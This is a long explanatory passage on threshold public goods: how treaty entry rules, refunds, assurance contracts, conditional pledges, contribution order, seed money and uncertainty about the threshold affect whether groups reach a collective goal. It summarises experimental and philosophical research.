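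Kyoto's lower threshold did not prevent hold-up. The United States, which had produced 36.1% of the relevant emissions, did not ratify, so the treaty could take effect only if the other countries that stayed out had a combined share of no more than 8.9%. Russia's share was 17.4%, so it had to ratify. According to Bolle, Russia joined only after lengthy negotiations and heavy discounts, and the treaty took effect in 2005.

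Bolle concludes that climate treaties should ask less of each country but set the threshold close to 100%. Large emitters would then know that the treaty depended on them, and small ones would also have a real chance of being decisive. Bolle adds that only countries almost certain to gain should sign. The test ban suggests that this condition is important, since misjudging one government's interests is enough to block a treaty that needs everyone.

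The rules for bringing the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement into force named no country. Montreal took effect less than 16 months after adoption, and Paris less than 11. Under the Paris rule, a country would have needed more than 45% of global emissions to block the agreement alone, and the largest emitter, China, had about 20%. These rules only partly explain the speed. Montreal also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and Paris lets each country set its own target, which makes joining easy.

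Entry thresholds usually make a country decisive only for bringing a treaty into force. The Paris Agreement stayed in force when the United States left in 2020. An adviser to a government considering leaving a treaty therefore can't rely on the entry threshold and has to estimate what the other members would do.

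## Refunds and conditional pledges

Strangers who cannot meet can rarely choose who among them will contribute, but an organiser can still change what happens to contributions when too few people make them. People in such a group may hold back because they fear that too few others will contribute and their own contribution will be wasted, or because they hope the others will pay without them. Researchers call the first motive fear and the second greed.

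In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) tested two rules that each remove one motive for not contributing. A refund rule returns contributions if the group falls short, which removes the fear of contributing for nothing. A forced-contribution rule makes everyone pay once enough people have volunteered, which removes the greed of free-riding on others' contributions. The table shows what a member gains or loses by contributing instead of abstaining.

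| Other contributors | Neither rule | Refund | Forced contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than $k-1$ | $-c$ | 0 | $-c$ |
| Exactly $k-1$ | $b-c$ | $b-c$ | $b-c$ |
| $k$ or more | $-c$ | $-c$ | 0 |

Seven players could each give up 5 towards a good worth 10 to each of them, the same stakes as in the ditch example. Contributions were somewhat higher with a refund than in the ordinary game, but the difference was not statistically significant. With forced contributions, groups that needed three volunteers succeeded every time, and groups that needed five succeeded 93% of the time. Dawes and colleagues concluded that greed was the main obstacle.

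One likely reason is that optimism about others' contributions has opposite effects under the two rules. With a refund, a player who expects many others to contribute has more reason to free ride. With forced contributions, a player gains nothing by free riding, so the same expectation makes volunteering safer. Suppose three of seven players must contribute and the others all do so with the same probability. Contributing is then worthwhile with a refund if that probability is below about a third, and with forced contributions if it is above about a third. If five must contribute, the cutoff is about two-thirds.

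Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, later had 12 groups of five play three versions of the game. They found that fear could also cause failure, though forced contribution still worked best. Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Efficiency in a forced contribution threshold public good game*, showed that even forced contribution can fail badly. Volunteering in their experiment cost 6. Groups of five that needed three volunteers for a good worth 13 succeeded in 90% of rounds. Groups of seven that needed five volunteers for a good worth 7, where a volunteer stood to gain 1 or lose 6, succeeded in only 4%.

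Some real situations involve fear alone. Cartwright and Stepanova give the example of employees who want to get rid of an incompetent manager. If enough of them complain, the manager goes and nobody suffers, but if too few do, those who complained face reprisals. Lee (2012), in *Gaining Assurances*, cites federal deposit insurance and the discount website Groupon as guarantees that reduce this kind of risk. Depositors who know their money is safe don't need to worry about whether others will withdraw theirs.

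### How a refund changes the calculation

Let $M$ be the number of other members who contribute. Without a refund, a self-interested member should contribute if

$$b\,\Pr(M = k-1) \ge c$$

With a refund, the member pays only if the project goes ahead, which happens when at least $k-1$ others contribute. The condition becomes

$$b\,\Pr(M = k-1) \ge c\,\Pr(M \ge k-1)$$

The member can ignore every case in which the project fails even with their contribution, and consider only how likely the contribution is to be decisive, given that the project goes ahead with it.

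Suppose 50 of 100 members must contribute, and each of the others does so independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each of the others contributes | Chance of success if this member contributes | Benefit needed without a refund | Benefit needed with a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 27,000 | 46,000 times the cost | 1.7 times the cost |
| 40% | 3.5% | 77 times the cost | 2.7 times the cost |
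| 50% | 58% | 12.6 times the cost | 7.3 times the cost |
| 60% | 98.7% | 116 times the cost | 115 times the cost |

When success is unlikely, the contributor will almost certainly get the money back, so the expected cost is tiny. If the project succeeds, it will probably be by a narrow margin, with this contribution among those needed. When success is nearly certain, the promise of a refund is worth almost nothing, and the contributor has the same reason to free ride as without it.

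In the first row, if $b$ is 20 times $c$, contributing has an expected gain of only 0.0004 times $c$, which the trouble of filling in a form would outweigh. A refund makes a hopeless project safe to support, but gives a self-interested person little reason to contribute.

A refund helps mainly by making total failure less stable. A lone contributor no longer loses anything, so even a small chance that others will join is a reason to contribute. With $b$ at 20 times $c$, the better mixed equilibrium hardly changes, and the group's chance of success rises only from about 84% to 86%. But members no longer need to start out fairly optimistic to reach that equilibrium.

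Group size also matters less to pessimists than to optimists. If a group of a million needs half its members and each of the others has a 40% chance of contributing, the benefit still has to be only about three times the cost. At 50%, it has to be about 630 times the cost, half of what it would be without a refund.

### The provision-point mechanism

In most fundraising, people choose how much to give. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed this case in 1989. In their provision-point mechanism, everyone offers any amount, and the organiser provides the good if the offers cover its cost. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back.

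Suppose five neighbours each value a footbridge at 20, and it costs 50. If the other four offer 40 in total, the fifth should offer the missing 10, or 15 if they offer only 35. So a total below 50 is unstable whenever one neighbour would gain by making up the difference. If nobody else offers anything, no neighbour gains by paying for the whole bridge, but a refundable offer is harmless. Bagnoli and Lipman excluded offers that are never better than some alternative, and required the remaining strategies to make sense even if others occasionally make mistakes. In every equilibrium that survives, the offers add up to exactly 50.

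In 1985 the New Democratic Party in Manitoba asked its larger donors for 250,000 dollars for an election campaign, promised refunds if it missed the target, and raised 251,300 dollars, according to *Voluntary provision of public goods* (Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee, 1992). This is weak evidence because it is a single success that someone chose to write about, but laboratory results for a single project were also encouraging. *Uniform Price Mechanisms for Threshold Public Goods Provision* (Li, Anderson and Swallow, 2012) reports that groups of five identical players hit the target exactly in 54% of rounds in a 1991 experiment by Bagnoli and McKee. In a 1998 experiment by Marks and Croson, the figure was 34%.

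The mechanism is less reliable when the group must also decide how much of the good to buy. Bagnoli and colleagues let groups of five fund up to four units one after another, with refunds for the first unit that fell short. It was efficient to buy at least three, but groups whose membership changed between rounds bought three in only 38 of 79 rounds.

### When refunds helped in experiments

In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) had groups of ten play up to 25 rounds, with 10 tokens per player per round. The table compares sessions in which the rewards for success were the same and players could give any amount.

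| Tokens needed, out of 100 | Rounds that succeeded without a refund | Rounds that succeeded with a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% | 41% |
| 50 | 14% | 38% |
| 75 | 8% | 24% |

Some of these comparisons included only a few groups, but the pattern fits the calculation. With the highest target and the smallest reward, contributions without a refund fell from an average of 36 tokens in the first five rounds to 2 in the last five. Two groups with a refund were still giving 74 and 66 tokens at the end, but they reached the target in only two and three of their 25 rounds. Players kept offering almost enough, presumably because each hoped somebody else would make up the difference.

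Cartwright and Stepanova (2015), in *The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games*, found that a refund helps only if people have little money relative to the target. They argue that it raises the success rate only where many groups would otherwise end up giving almost nothing. An adviser can therefore look at how similar appeals did without refunds. If contributions usually collapsed, a refund may help the next appeal succeed, but if they usually came close to the target, it will probably change little.

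Organisers must also decide what to do with money above the target. In Marks and Croson's experiment, people gave more when the surplus bought more of the good. Returning the surplus in proportion to what each person gave made no significant difference in that experiment, but a 2005 experiment by Gailmard and Palfrey found that it raised contributions when people knew only how much they themselves valued the good.

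Li and colleagues tested a rule that caps what anyone pays. Suppose a project costs 50 and five people offer 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4, a total of 60. With a cap of 13, the first two pay 13 each and the others pay their full offers, which raises exactly 50. This rule had the highest success rate of the four they compared. Under another rule, everyone who contributed paid the same price. That rule attracted the largest offers but had the lowest success rate, because total offers can exceed the cost even when no single price would raise enough, as with the five offers above.

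### A field test with 3,000 households

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested refunds in a real appeal, writing to 3,000 Florida households on behalf of a university's new environmental policy centre. They divided the households into six groups of 500, asked each group to fund one 3,000-dollar computer, and promised a refund to three of the groups. The appeals also differed in how much money the centre already had, which affected donations far more than the refund did.

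The refund groups gave 3,017 dollars in total, 21% more than the 2,492 dollars the other groups gave. Refunds did not attract more donors, since 91 people gave with a refund and 92 without. Donors in the refund groups gave more on average, but a single gift of 250 dollars accounts for nearly half of the difference in the totals.

Two of the three refund appeals missed their targets, so the centre had to return 1,242 dollars. It kept 1,775 dollars from the refund groups, less than it kept from the others. The appeals were also a weak test of refunds, because the letters without a refund promised to spend the money on the centre's other costs if the appeal fell short. Donors who cared about the centre had little reason to fear that their gift would be wasted, even without a refund.

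### Paying contributors when the project fails

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, under which people who sign up get their money back plus a bonus if too few others sign.

Suppose an organiser offers each farmer who signs up to clear the ditch a bonus of 1 if fewer than three sign. A farmer who expects at most one other to sign now gains 1 by signing, and a farmer who expects exactly two others to sign gains 5. Failure is no longer an equilibrium, so if the farmers see this, the organiser never has to pay the bonus. If all seven farmers are needed, signing is each farmer's best choice whatever the others do, which is why Tabarrok called the contract dominant. But if only three are needed, a farmer who expects three others to sign still does better by not signing.

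The bonus can also attract people who do not want the project. In the example with 100 members, suppose each of the others has a 40% chance of signing and the bonus is a tenth of the cost. On average, a signer receives 0.097$c$ in bonuses and pays 0.035$c$, so signing is worthwhile even for someone who places no value on the project. If enough people sign for that reason, the project succeeds and they have to pay for something they did not want.

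In a 2021 paper, Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested refund bonuses in a laboratory version of crowdfunding. They found that bonuses could raise the success rate by half or more. Offering them only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone, and cost less.

### Pledges that bind only if enough others sign

A conditional pledge has the same effect as a refund, because nobody pays until the organiser has counted the signatures. It can also create a threshold where there was none. In the linear game with 100 players, each contributed unit returns only 0.02 to the person who gives it. Suppose a pledge to contribute takes effect only if at least 60 players sign. If exactly 59 others sign, a player who also signs contributes 1 and receives 1.20, a gain of 0.20. If 60 or more others sign, signing leaves that player 0.98 worse off.

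Requiring more signatures improves the incentive to sign but makes the pledge more fragile. If all 100 must sign, a decisive signature brings a gain of 1 and nobody can free ride, but a single refusal keeps the pledge from taking effect, as with the test ban treaty.

*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler 2026) analyses a pledge backed by a penalty. Two suspects would each serve one year if both stayed silent and five if both confessed, but each is tempted to confess because it shortens their own sentence. They can agree beforehand that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. If the agreement takes effect only when both sign, a suspect never does worse by signing. Fligler calls signing strictly dominant, but if the other suspect refuses, signing and refusing have the same result. With many players, such an agreement has the same hold-up problem as any treaty that requires unanimity.

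The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact sets its threshold lower. Each US state that joins promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the members control 270 of the 538 votes, enough to decide the election. After Maine joined in 2024, the members had 209. A state that joins early keeps its existing rules until the compact takes effect, so it does not risk giving up its votes alone.

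### Free riding, lost time and broken promises

Refunds do not stop free riding by people who expect the project to succeed. If an adviser tells a self-interested member that an appeal is almost certain to reach its target, that member has a good reason not to contribute, with or without a refund. Forcing members to contribute removes that reason, if the organiser has the power to do so. A voluntary group can instead call on exactly as many of its willing members as it needs, as in the scheme that Battaglini and Palfrey study, although members may still hesitate to volunteer.

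Many contributions also cannot be returned. A supporter who has travelled to a committee meeting cannot get the afternoon back, and a boat owner who has stayed in harbour cannot recover the season's catch. An organiser can hold money in an account until the total is known, but cannot do the same with contributions like these. The group therefore has to collect promises before anyone acts, and then somebody has to make sure people keep them.

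The Free State Project, a libertarian campaign, asked people to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature. It reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 people had moved. Those who kept the promise had nothing they could reclaim when others broke it. The problem is worse for a fishing agreement, because a boat owner who keeps the promise may not find out until the end of the season that the others kept fishing. Before telling an actor that a conditional pledge is safe to sign, an adviser needs to know who will check the others' conduct and whether the actor can stop complying as soon as the others do.

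## Contributing in turn and committing early

Members who can see each other's choices may not need a pledge or a forecast. Suppose the five supporters in the committee example announce in turn whether they will attend, and cannot change their answers. Three must attend for the proposal to pass, the trip costs 4, and passing the proposal is worth 10 to each supporter. An adviser can work out what each should do by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last supporter back to the first.

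1. The fifth supporter should attend only if exactly two others have said yes.
2. The fourth should attend only if exactly one has. If two have, the fourth can leave the last place to the fifth.
3. The third should attend only if nobody has. If one has, the fourth and fifth will supply the other two.
4. The second can refuse, because even if the first has refused too, the three who remain will all attend.
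5. The first can refuse for the same reason.

So the first two refuse and end with 10 each, and the last three attend and end with 6 each. *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (Rapoport, 1997) gives the general result that the first $n-k$ members abstain and the last $k$ contribute. A self-interested member should contribute exactly when the number of contributions still needed equals the number of members yet to choose, including that member. Nobody wastes a trip, and the adviser doesn't have to estimate a probability.

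The first two supporters gain by refusing because the others can see their refusals and know they are final. After two refusals, the threshold can be reached only if the other three all contribute. If the first supporter could still change their mind, the third might refuse too and wait for the first to contribute. The United States' refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol had a similar effect, since it made Russia's ratification essential.

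### When a later member makes a mistake

A supporter who says yes too early does the group no harm, because one of the later supporters then stays at home. But once two have refused, a single mistake by any of the last three defeats the proposal. The third supporter should therefore consider how reliable the fourth and fifth are. If each of them will attend with probability $r$, the third gains by attending only if $r^2$ is above 0.4, so $r$ must be above 63%. The fifth supporter doesn't face this risk, because they can see everyone else's choice.

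Suppose each later supporter does the opposite of what the rule prescribes one time in ten. The proposal then passes 83% of the time if the first supporter attends and 74% if they refuse. That nine-point increase is worth 0.9 to the first supporter, far less than the trip costs, but 4.6 to the five supporters together. Someone who counts everyone's gain equally should attend even when deciding first.

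### What people do when they can see that they are decisive

Erev and Rapoport (1990), in *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, tested the game with groups of five, in which three players had to give up a sum of money. Groups did significantly better when members chose in turn and saw all earlier choices than when they chose privately. According to McEvoy (2010), in *Not It*, the groups that chose in turn succeeded in 66.7% of trials but followed the predicted order exactly in only 3 of 15.

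In a second experiment, Erev and Rapoport showed some players only the earlier refusals and others only the earlier contributions. Groups that saw refusals did significantly better, probably because members can see from a count of refusals when the group needs everyone who is left, while a count of contributions may only encourage them to leave the rest to others. An organiser who publishes a running total of supporters might therefore do better to publish how many people have declined.

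Knowing the order without seeing the choices helps much less. Rapoport put 70 students in groups of seven that needed four contributors, and told them only their place in the order. About 15% contributed when they were first and 40% when they were last, although players couldn't tell from their place what the others had done. At the rates in that experiment, a group would get four contributors only about one time in nine.

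Rapoport also reports on groups of five that drew points from a common pool and got nothing if their requests added up to more than it held. The pool held 500 points on average. When players could see the earlier requests, those who went early asked for more, with the first player requesting 172 on average and the last 102. The requests came to 638 in total, so making them visible didn't protect the pool. Some players in last place deliberately asked for too much when the others had left them little.

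Being decisive also matters less to people who are unsure of the outcome. Chen, Au and Komorita (1996), in *Sequential Choice in a Step-Level Public-Goods Dilemma*, varied criticality and uncertainty in groups of four and six students. Uncertainty reduced cooperation when a member's choice was highly critical and raised it slightly when it was not. The third supporter's calculation suggests one reason, since a decisive contribution is still wasted if somebody later fails to contribute.

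Coats, Gronberg and Grosskopf (2009), in *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds*, found that contributing in turn was more efficient than contributing simultaneously, with or without a full refund. The refund clearly improved efficiency only when people contributed simultaneously, presumably because people who can see what others have given need less protection against wasting their money.

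McEvoy studied what happens when nobody fixes the order of decisions. Groups of ten students had 60 seconds to decide whether to join a coalition, while a screen showed how many had joined, refused or not yet decided. Each decision was final, and joining cost nothing if the coalition failed to form. Each member's contribution was worth 3 to everyone in the group. In one version it cost the contributor 7, so members gained only if at least three people joined. In the other it cost about 15, so they needed at least six.

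| Members needed, out of 10 | Rounds in which a coalition formed | Coalitions of exactly that size | Coalitions that depended on the last person to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 30% | 4% |
| 6 | 62% | 88% | 41% |

When the coalition needed only three members, most of the early decisions were to join, and those who wanted to free ride tended to wait, although in theory people should hurry to refuse. When it needed six, at least half of the people in each of the first four places refused, as the theory predicts.

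But 20 of the 52 rounds with the higher threshold failed. In each, somebody refused or ran out of time when the coalition needed everyone who had not yet decided. That person stood to gain about 3 if all the others joined, while each of the four who had already refused stood to gain 18. McEvoy could not tell whether such people were punishing the free riders or whether the higher threshold caused the failures in some other way. Either way, an adviser should not assume that a member will contribute just because everybody can see that it is in that member's interest.

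Other experiments do find punishment. Cooper and Stockman (2002), in *Learning to Punish*, found that players in three-person groups punished free riders more often as they gained experience. Normann and Rau (2015), in *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, found that pairs did better when they moved in turn, even though second movers often punished first movers who gave less than half of the target. When a group plays repeatedly, members can share the advantage of refusing. Riyanto and Roy (2017), in *It's Your Turn*, report that groups of three with equal resources took turns contributing without communicating.

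### Giving in stages

Many groups raise money over months, so each member can give a little, see what the others give, and then give more. Whether this helps depends on whether the group can stop rewarding someone who falls behind in their giving.

Anat Admati and Motty Perry (1991) analysed a discouraging case in which two partners take turns paying towards a project. The project is worth nothing until it is finished, and neither partner can recover what they have paid. Suppose the finished project is worth 100 to each partner, and a delay of one turn reduces the value of a gain by 10%.

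A partner will pay the whole remaining bill if it is 10 or less, because waiting for the other to pay it would lose 10 through delay. One turn earlier, a partner will pay up to 17.1 to bring the bill down to 10. In the turns before that, the limits are 13.9, 11.2 and so on. Over any number of turns, these payments never add up to more than 100, which is what one partner would have paid alone. A project that costs 120 therefore never starts, although it is worth 200 to the pair. Money already spent gives the other partner no reason to pay, so neither is willing to put in much early on.

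Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews (2000) found a way out when both partners pay in every round and each stops for good if the other falls short. Suppose every unit that either of two neighbours gives is worth 0.6 to each of them, and each also gets a bonus of 2 when the total reaches 100. Neither would give 50 in a single round, because holding back would save 20 after allowing for the lost return and forfeit only the bonus. But they can get there in five rounds:

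- In the last round, each is willing to give 5, which costs 2 after the return and secures the bonus.
- That round leaves each of them 3 better off, so in the fourth round each will give 7.5 to keep the other from stopping.
- By the same reasoning, each will give 11.25 in the third round and about 16.9 in the second, which leaves only 9.4 each for the first.

The bonus is small but essential. Without it, neither would give anything in the last round, so neither would have a reason to give in the fourth, and so on back to the first. An adviser should therefore check that finishing brings some benefit of its own, and that members can see a missed payment soon enough to stop giving.

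How much a group contributes also depends on whether members can take their contributions back. Marco Battaglini, Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey (2014) studied a lasting public good that a group builds up over time. If members can withdraw from it, anyone who adds more risks having others take it out. If withdrawal is impossible, the others can at most stop adding, and very patient members can get close to the efficient level. In their later laboratory experiment, groups built up more of the good when contributions were irreversible, but still less than the efficient level.

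Experiments with thresholds offer tentative evidence of the same effect. McEvoy cites two studies by Goren, Kurzban and Rapoport in which players could act at any moment. Groups succeeded 82% to 89% of the time when contributions were irrevocable, and 72% to 74% of the time when players could withdraw them. The studies differed in other ways too, so the gap is only suggestive. In a game without a threshold, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues found evidence that letting players commit in small steps can raise contributions (*Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, 2001).

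### Whether an early gift brings in more or lets others off

The economist Hal Varian argued in 1994 that the power to commit early makes free riding worse. Suppose one neighbour would pay for street lamps until there were ten, and another would stop at eight. If they choose simultaneously, the keener neighbour pays for all ten. If the keener neighbour can commit first, they do better to pay for none and let the other buy eight, which leaves the street with two fewer lamps. Street lamps here are a smooth good, and each one that one neighbour provides is one the other need not buy.

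Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues tested Varian's argument in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009). Moving in turn lowered total contributions, as Varian predicted, but the first movers gave more than he expected because some second movers punished a low contribution by giving less than was in their own interest. When Nosenzo and Sefton (2012) let players choose when to move, they avoided the order that lowers contributions and tended to delay instead.

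Fundraisers nevertheless usually begin a campaign by announcing a large first gift, known as seed money. In 1998 the economist James Andreoni offered an explanation based on thresholds. If a project has a fixed cost that no donor would cover alone, everyone may give nothing because they expect nothing from the others. A large enough first gift rules this out, because the remaining donors would rather pay the rest than see the project fail.

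Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2009), in *Seeds to Succeed*, tested this with pairs of students. Each unit given earned each player 50 cents, but only if the total reached a minimum. The first three units cost the giver 40 cents each, the next four 70 cents each, and any further units $1.10 each.

With a minimum of eight units, neither player would pay for the project alone, since it cost 5.10 dollars and returned 4. But if the first player gave two units, the second could supply the other six for 3.30 dollars and still profit. When the second player saw the first player's gift, pairs reached the minimum 76% of the time, compared with 40% when the second player did not see it, and average earnings were 27% higher.

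With a minimum of six units, moving in turn brought no benefit. More than 80% of pairs succeeded whether or not they moved in turn, and players who could not see each other's gifts gave more, apparently to be safe. Small first gifts were risky. The second player let the project fail 40% of the time when the first gave only one of the six units, and 20% of the time when the first gave two of eight.

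Bracha and colleagues also ran the game without a minimum. Above three units, each extra unit from the first player led the second to give about 0.29 more. The first player needed the second to give 0.4 more to break even, so leading by example raised total contributions but left the leader worse off.

List and Lucking-Reiley tested seed money outside the laboratory in the same Florida appeal they used to test refunds. The letters told households that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the 3,000 dollars needed for their group's computer. Each row combines two of the six groups, and so covers two computers.

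| Seed money per computer | Households that gave | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 dollars | 3.7% | 15.42 dollars | 581 dollars |
| 1,000 dollars | 6.4% | 26.12 dollars | 1,668 dollars |
| 2,000 dollars | 8.2% | 39.87 dollars | 3,260 dollars |

Donations rose more than fivefold from the first row to the last. Since each row covers two computers, every extra dollar of seed money brought in roughly 80 cents from others. An early donor could therefore expect others to add a substantial amount, but less than the gift itself.

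Andreoni's theory may not fully explain this. The two groups with the most seed money each gave well over the 1,000 dollars still needed for their computer, which means many donors were doing more than helping to reach the target. As Bracha and colleagues note, a large first gift may also persuade people that a charity is good.

### Deciding whether to commit early

The adviser should first ask what the others would do if the actor waited. In the committee with occasional mistakes, a first supporter who attends raises the chance of success by nine percentage points, but also reduces the average number of later supporters who attend from 2.5 to 1.8, so most of the contribution replaces somebody else's. The more likely the others are to succeed without the actor, the more an early contribution just replaces theirs. If they would probably give up otherwise, it is more likely to get them to contribute.

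For that to work, the first gift must leave a task that the others would gain by finishing. Suppose the five neighbours each value a footbridge at 20. If it costs 50, the other four can afford it without the first neighbour, whose early gift may only reduce their bills. If it costs 90, the four will pay at most 80 together. A first gift of 10 is just enough in theory, but it leaves the others with no gain and a good reason to resent the giver. A first gift of 18, which is an equal share, leaves everyone 2 better off if the others split the rest equally.

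The others must also see the commitment and believe that the actor can't reverse it. If a boat owner announces a season in harbour but could sail again next week, the rest of the fleet has little reason to follow.

Refusing early benefits a self-interested actor only if the remaining members can reach the threshold, know that every one of them must contribute, and will not let the project fail out of anger. In the footbridge example with a cost of 50, suppose the actor can either pay an equal share of 10 and be sure of the bridge, or refuse and leave the whole bill to the other four. Refusing is better only if the chance that they will still pay is above 50%.

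## When nobody knows where the threshold lies

The supporters in the committee example knew that three of them had to attend, but often nobody knows the number. McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, gives the examples of residents who don't know how many requests will get the city to install a traffic signal, and plotters who don't know how many allies a coup needs. An adviser can still estimate the chance that one more contribution will be decisive.

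Suppose 100 families fish a lake. The stock will collapse if the season's catch goes above some limit, and biologists can say only that the limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 9,001 to 10,000. If the others take 9,400 fish, one more fish causes the collapse only if the limit is exactly 9,400, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. In general, if the trigger is equally likely to lie at any of $W$ points, one more unit has a $1/W$ chance of setting it off. The adviser doesn't need a precise forecast of the others' catch, because the chance is the same for any total within the range. Below the range, one more fish is safe, and above it, the limit has already been passed.

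Say a fish sells for 5 and a collapse would cost each family 500, or 50,000 in all. Catching one more fish then has an expected cost of 50 to the village, and the family that catches it bears only 0.50 of that. A self-interested fisher should take the fish, but one who cares about the other families' losses more than about 9% as much as their own should leave it in the lake.

### The expected effect and the average effect

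Raising the catch from 9,001 to 10,001 is certain to destroy the stock, so catching those 1,000 extra fish does an average of 50 in damage per fish. The expected damage from catching one more fish is also 50. Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the two figures normally match when people don't know where the trigger is.

Kagan's example is a butcher who sells chickens from factory farms and orders another 25 after every 25 sales. Most purchases change nothing. But a buyer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise 25 more chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken. The buyer doesn't need to know how many sales trigger an order. If the number is $T$, the chance is about $1/T$ and the effect about $T$ chickens, so the expected effect is still one chicken. Someone who thinks a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it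 therefore has a reason not to buy.

Kagan shows that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the total number of buyers, not on whether that buyer was the 25th. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two with 66 buyers, so nobody's purchase made a difference, not even the 50th. If exactly 50 people buy, each of the 50 was decisive. A buyer's chance of making a difference is therefore the chance that the total is an exact multiple of 25.

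Kagan accepts that this reason for not buying disappears if the buyer learns from reliable figures that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, because one more purchase wouldn't change the number of chickens.

Some harms seem to have no trigger. Kagan adapts a case of Parfit's in which 1,000 people each control a switch that adds a tiny current to a torture machine. The victim can't feel the difference any one switch makes, but all of them together cause agony. Kagan replies that if the victim answers "no" when asked about pain at the start and "yes" at the end, the answer must change at some switch. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, argues instead that a series of exactly equal levels of pain could never end in agony, so some switches must make a difference even if the victim can't detect it. If either is right, an adviser should doubt that every small contribution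 to a serious harm does nothing.

### Buffers and waste

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, objects that a trigger can exist without one purchase having a $1/T$ chance of reaching it. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. He would print 25,000 next month if he sold more than 18,000 this month. A customer who knows all this can be almost sure that sales are well below the trigger.

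If sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, one purchase adds less than a ten-millionth of a shirt to next month's expected production. This figure is as fragile as the coin-toss estimates for elections, because it relies on sales being certain to follow their past pattern. If there is a 1% chance that the shirts become fashionable and sales fall anywhere from 10,000 to 30,000, one purchase adds about 0.0025 of a shirt. That is still far below one, so the objection holds for Richard's shirts.

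Budolfson argues that real supply chains are similar. Shops and wholesalers sell out-of-date meat for dog food, which absorbs small changes in demand. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, even if the price moves by a cent. On this view, the expected effect of a single purchase is much closer to zero than to the average effect.

Hedden replies that buffers move triggers further apart without removing them. If triggers become ten times rarer and each has ten times the effect, the expected effect stays the same. A price change too small to affect this year's herd may still influence how many ranchers stay in business later. For the chance of setting off a trigger to be negligible, a buyer would need to know roughly where the triggers are and how many other people will buy. Richard's customer knows both, but hardly anyone who buys a chicken does.

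Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, cite an estimate which implies that if people bought a million extra chickens, farms would produce about 760,000 more once prices had adjusted. Each extra purchase would therefore add 0.76 chickens on average, so today's purchase can have a far smaller effect only if some of the others would have a larger one. Isaacs and colleagues see little reason to expect that. A million chickens, spread over a week and across the United States, come to fewer than three per supermarket.

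The second argument from Isaacs and colleagues allows for large buffers and very uneven effects. Suppose a buyer's forecast of yearly US consumption is a bell curve centred on 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million. The total then has at most a 4% chance of falling within any given range of one million chickens. They prove that if a million extra purchases never add more than two million chickens to production, the expected effect of one purchase is at least $0.76 - 2 \times 0.04$, or 0.68 chickens. Production may respond in sudden jumps, but a buyer who doesn't know the total has to average over them.

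They also point out that waste alone doesn't show that a purchase is harmless. A buffer makes a purchase harmless only if it keeps the purchase from affecting the shop's orders. A shop that orders its expected sales plus 1,000 throws away more than one that orders exactly what it expects to sell, but both change their orders by the same amount when sales change.

So the replies are convincing for chickens but don't overcome the objection for T-shirts. An adviser can tell which kind of case they have by comparing their uncertainty about the total with the distance between triggers. If the range of likely totals includes several triggers, the average effect is a good estimate. If the total almost certainly lies well between two triggers, the expected effect is close to zero. In a village that has never taken more than 5,000 fish a season, it would be false to tell a family that taking one more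 fish causes an expected loss of 50.

### How a wider range changes the incentive to contribute

The other members are also uncertain about the threshold, which affects whether they contribute. If $C$ members contribute, each is decisive only if the threshold is exactly $C$. McBride shows that it is an equilibrium for $C$ members to contribute if the threshold has a probability of at least $c/b$ of being $C$ and at most $c/b$ of being $C+1$, where $c$ is the cost of contributing and $b$ is each member's gain if the project succeeds. When every threshold in the range is equally likely, usually the only equilibria are that nobody contributes or that enough people do to reach the top of the range.

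| Possible thresholds | Chance that a contributor is decisive | Most contributors at a cost of 4 | At a cost of 2.5 | At a cost of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 to 6 | 33% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 to 7 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 to 8 | 14% | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 to 9 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When contributing costs 4, a little uncertainty about the threshold is enough to stop everyone from contributing. With three possible thresholds instead of one, a contribution is decisive a third of the time, so its expected gain is 3.3, which is less than it costs.

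When a contribution costs 1.2, uncertainty at first raises contributions. If the threshold could be anything from 3 to 7, a contribution still brings an expected gain of 2, so a sixth and a seventh neighbour have a reason to join the first five, and the project is then certain to succeed. Contributions collapse only at the widest range. McBride proves that, for a large class of distributions, a small increase in uncertainty raises contributions if the good is valuable enough compared with the cost, and otherwise lowers them. Shmuel Nitzan and Richard Romano found in 1990 that a first increase in uncertainty often raises contributions when people can give any amount, too.

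A little concern for others again changes the advice. With a range of 1 to 9 and a cost of 1.2, a neighbour who values each of the others' gains at just 1% of their own should contribute. At a cost of 4, the figure rises to 29%. The advice holds even if nobody else contributes, because one contribution might be enough.

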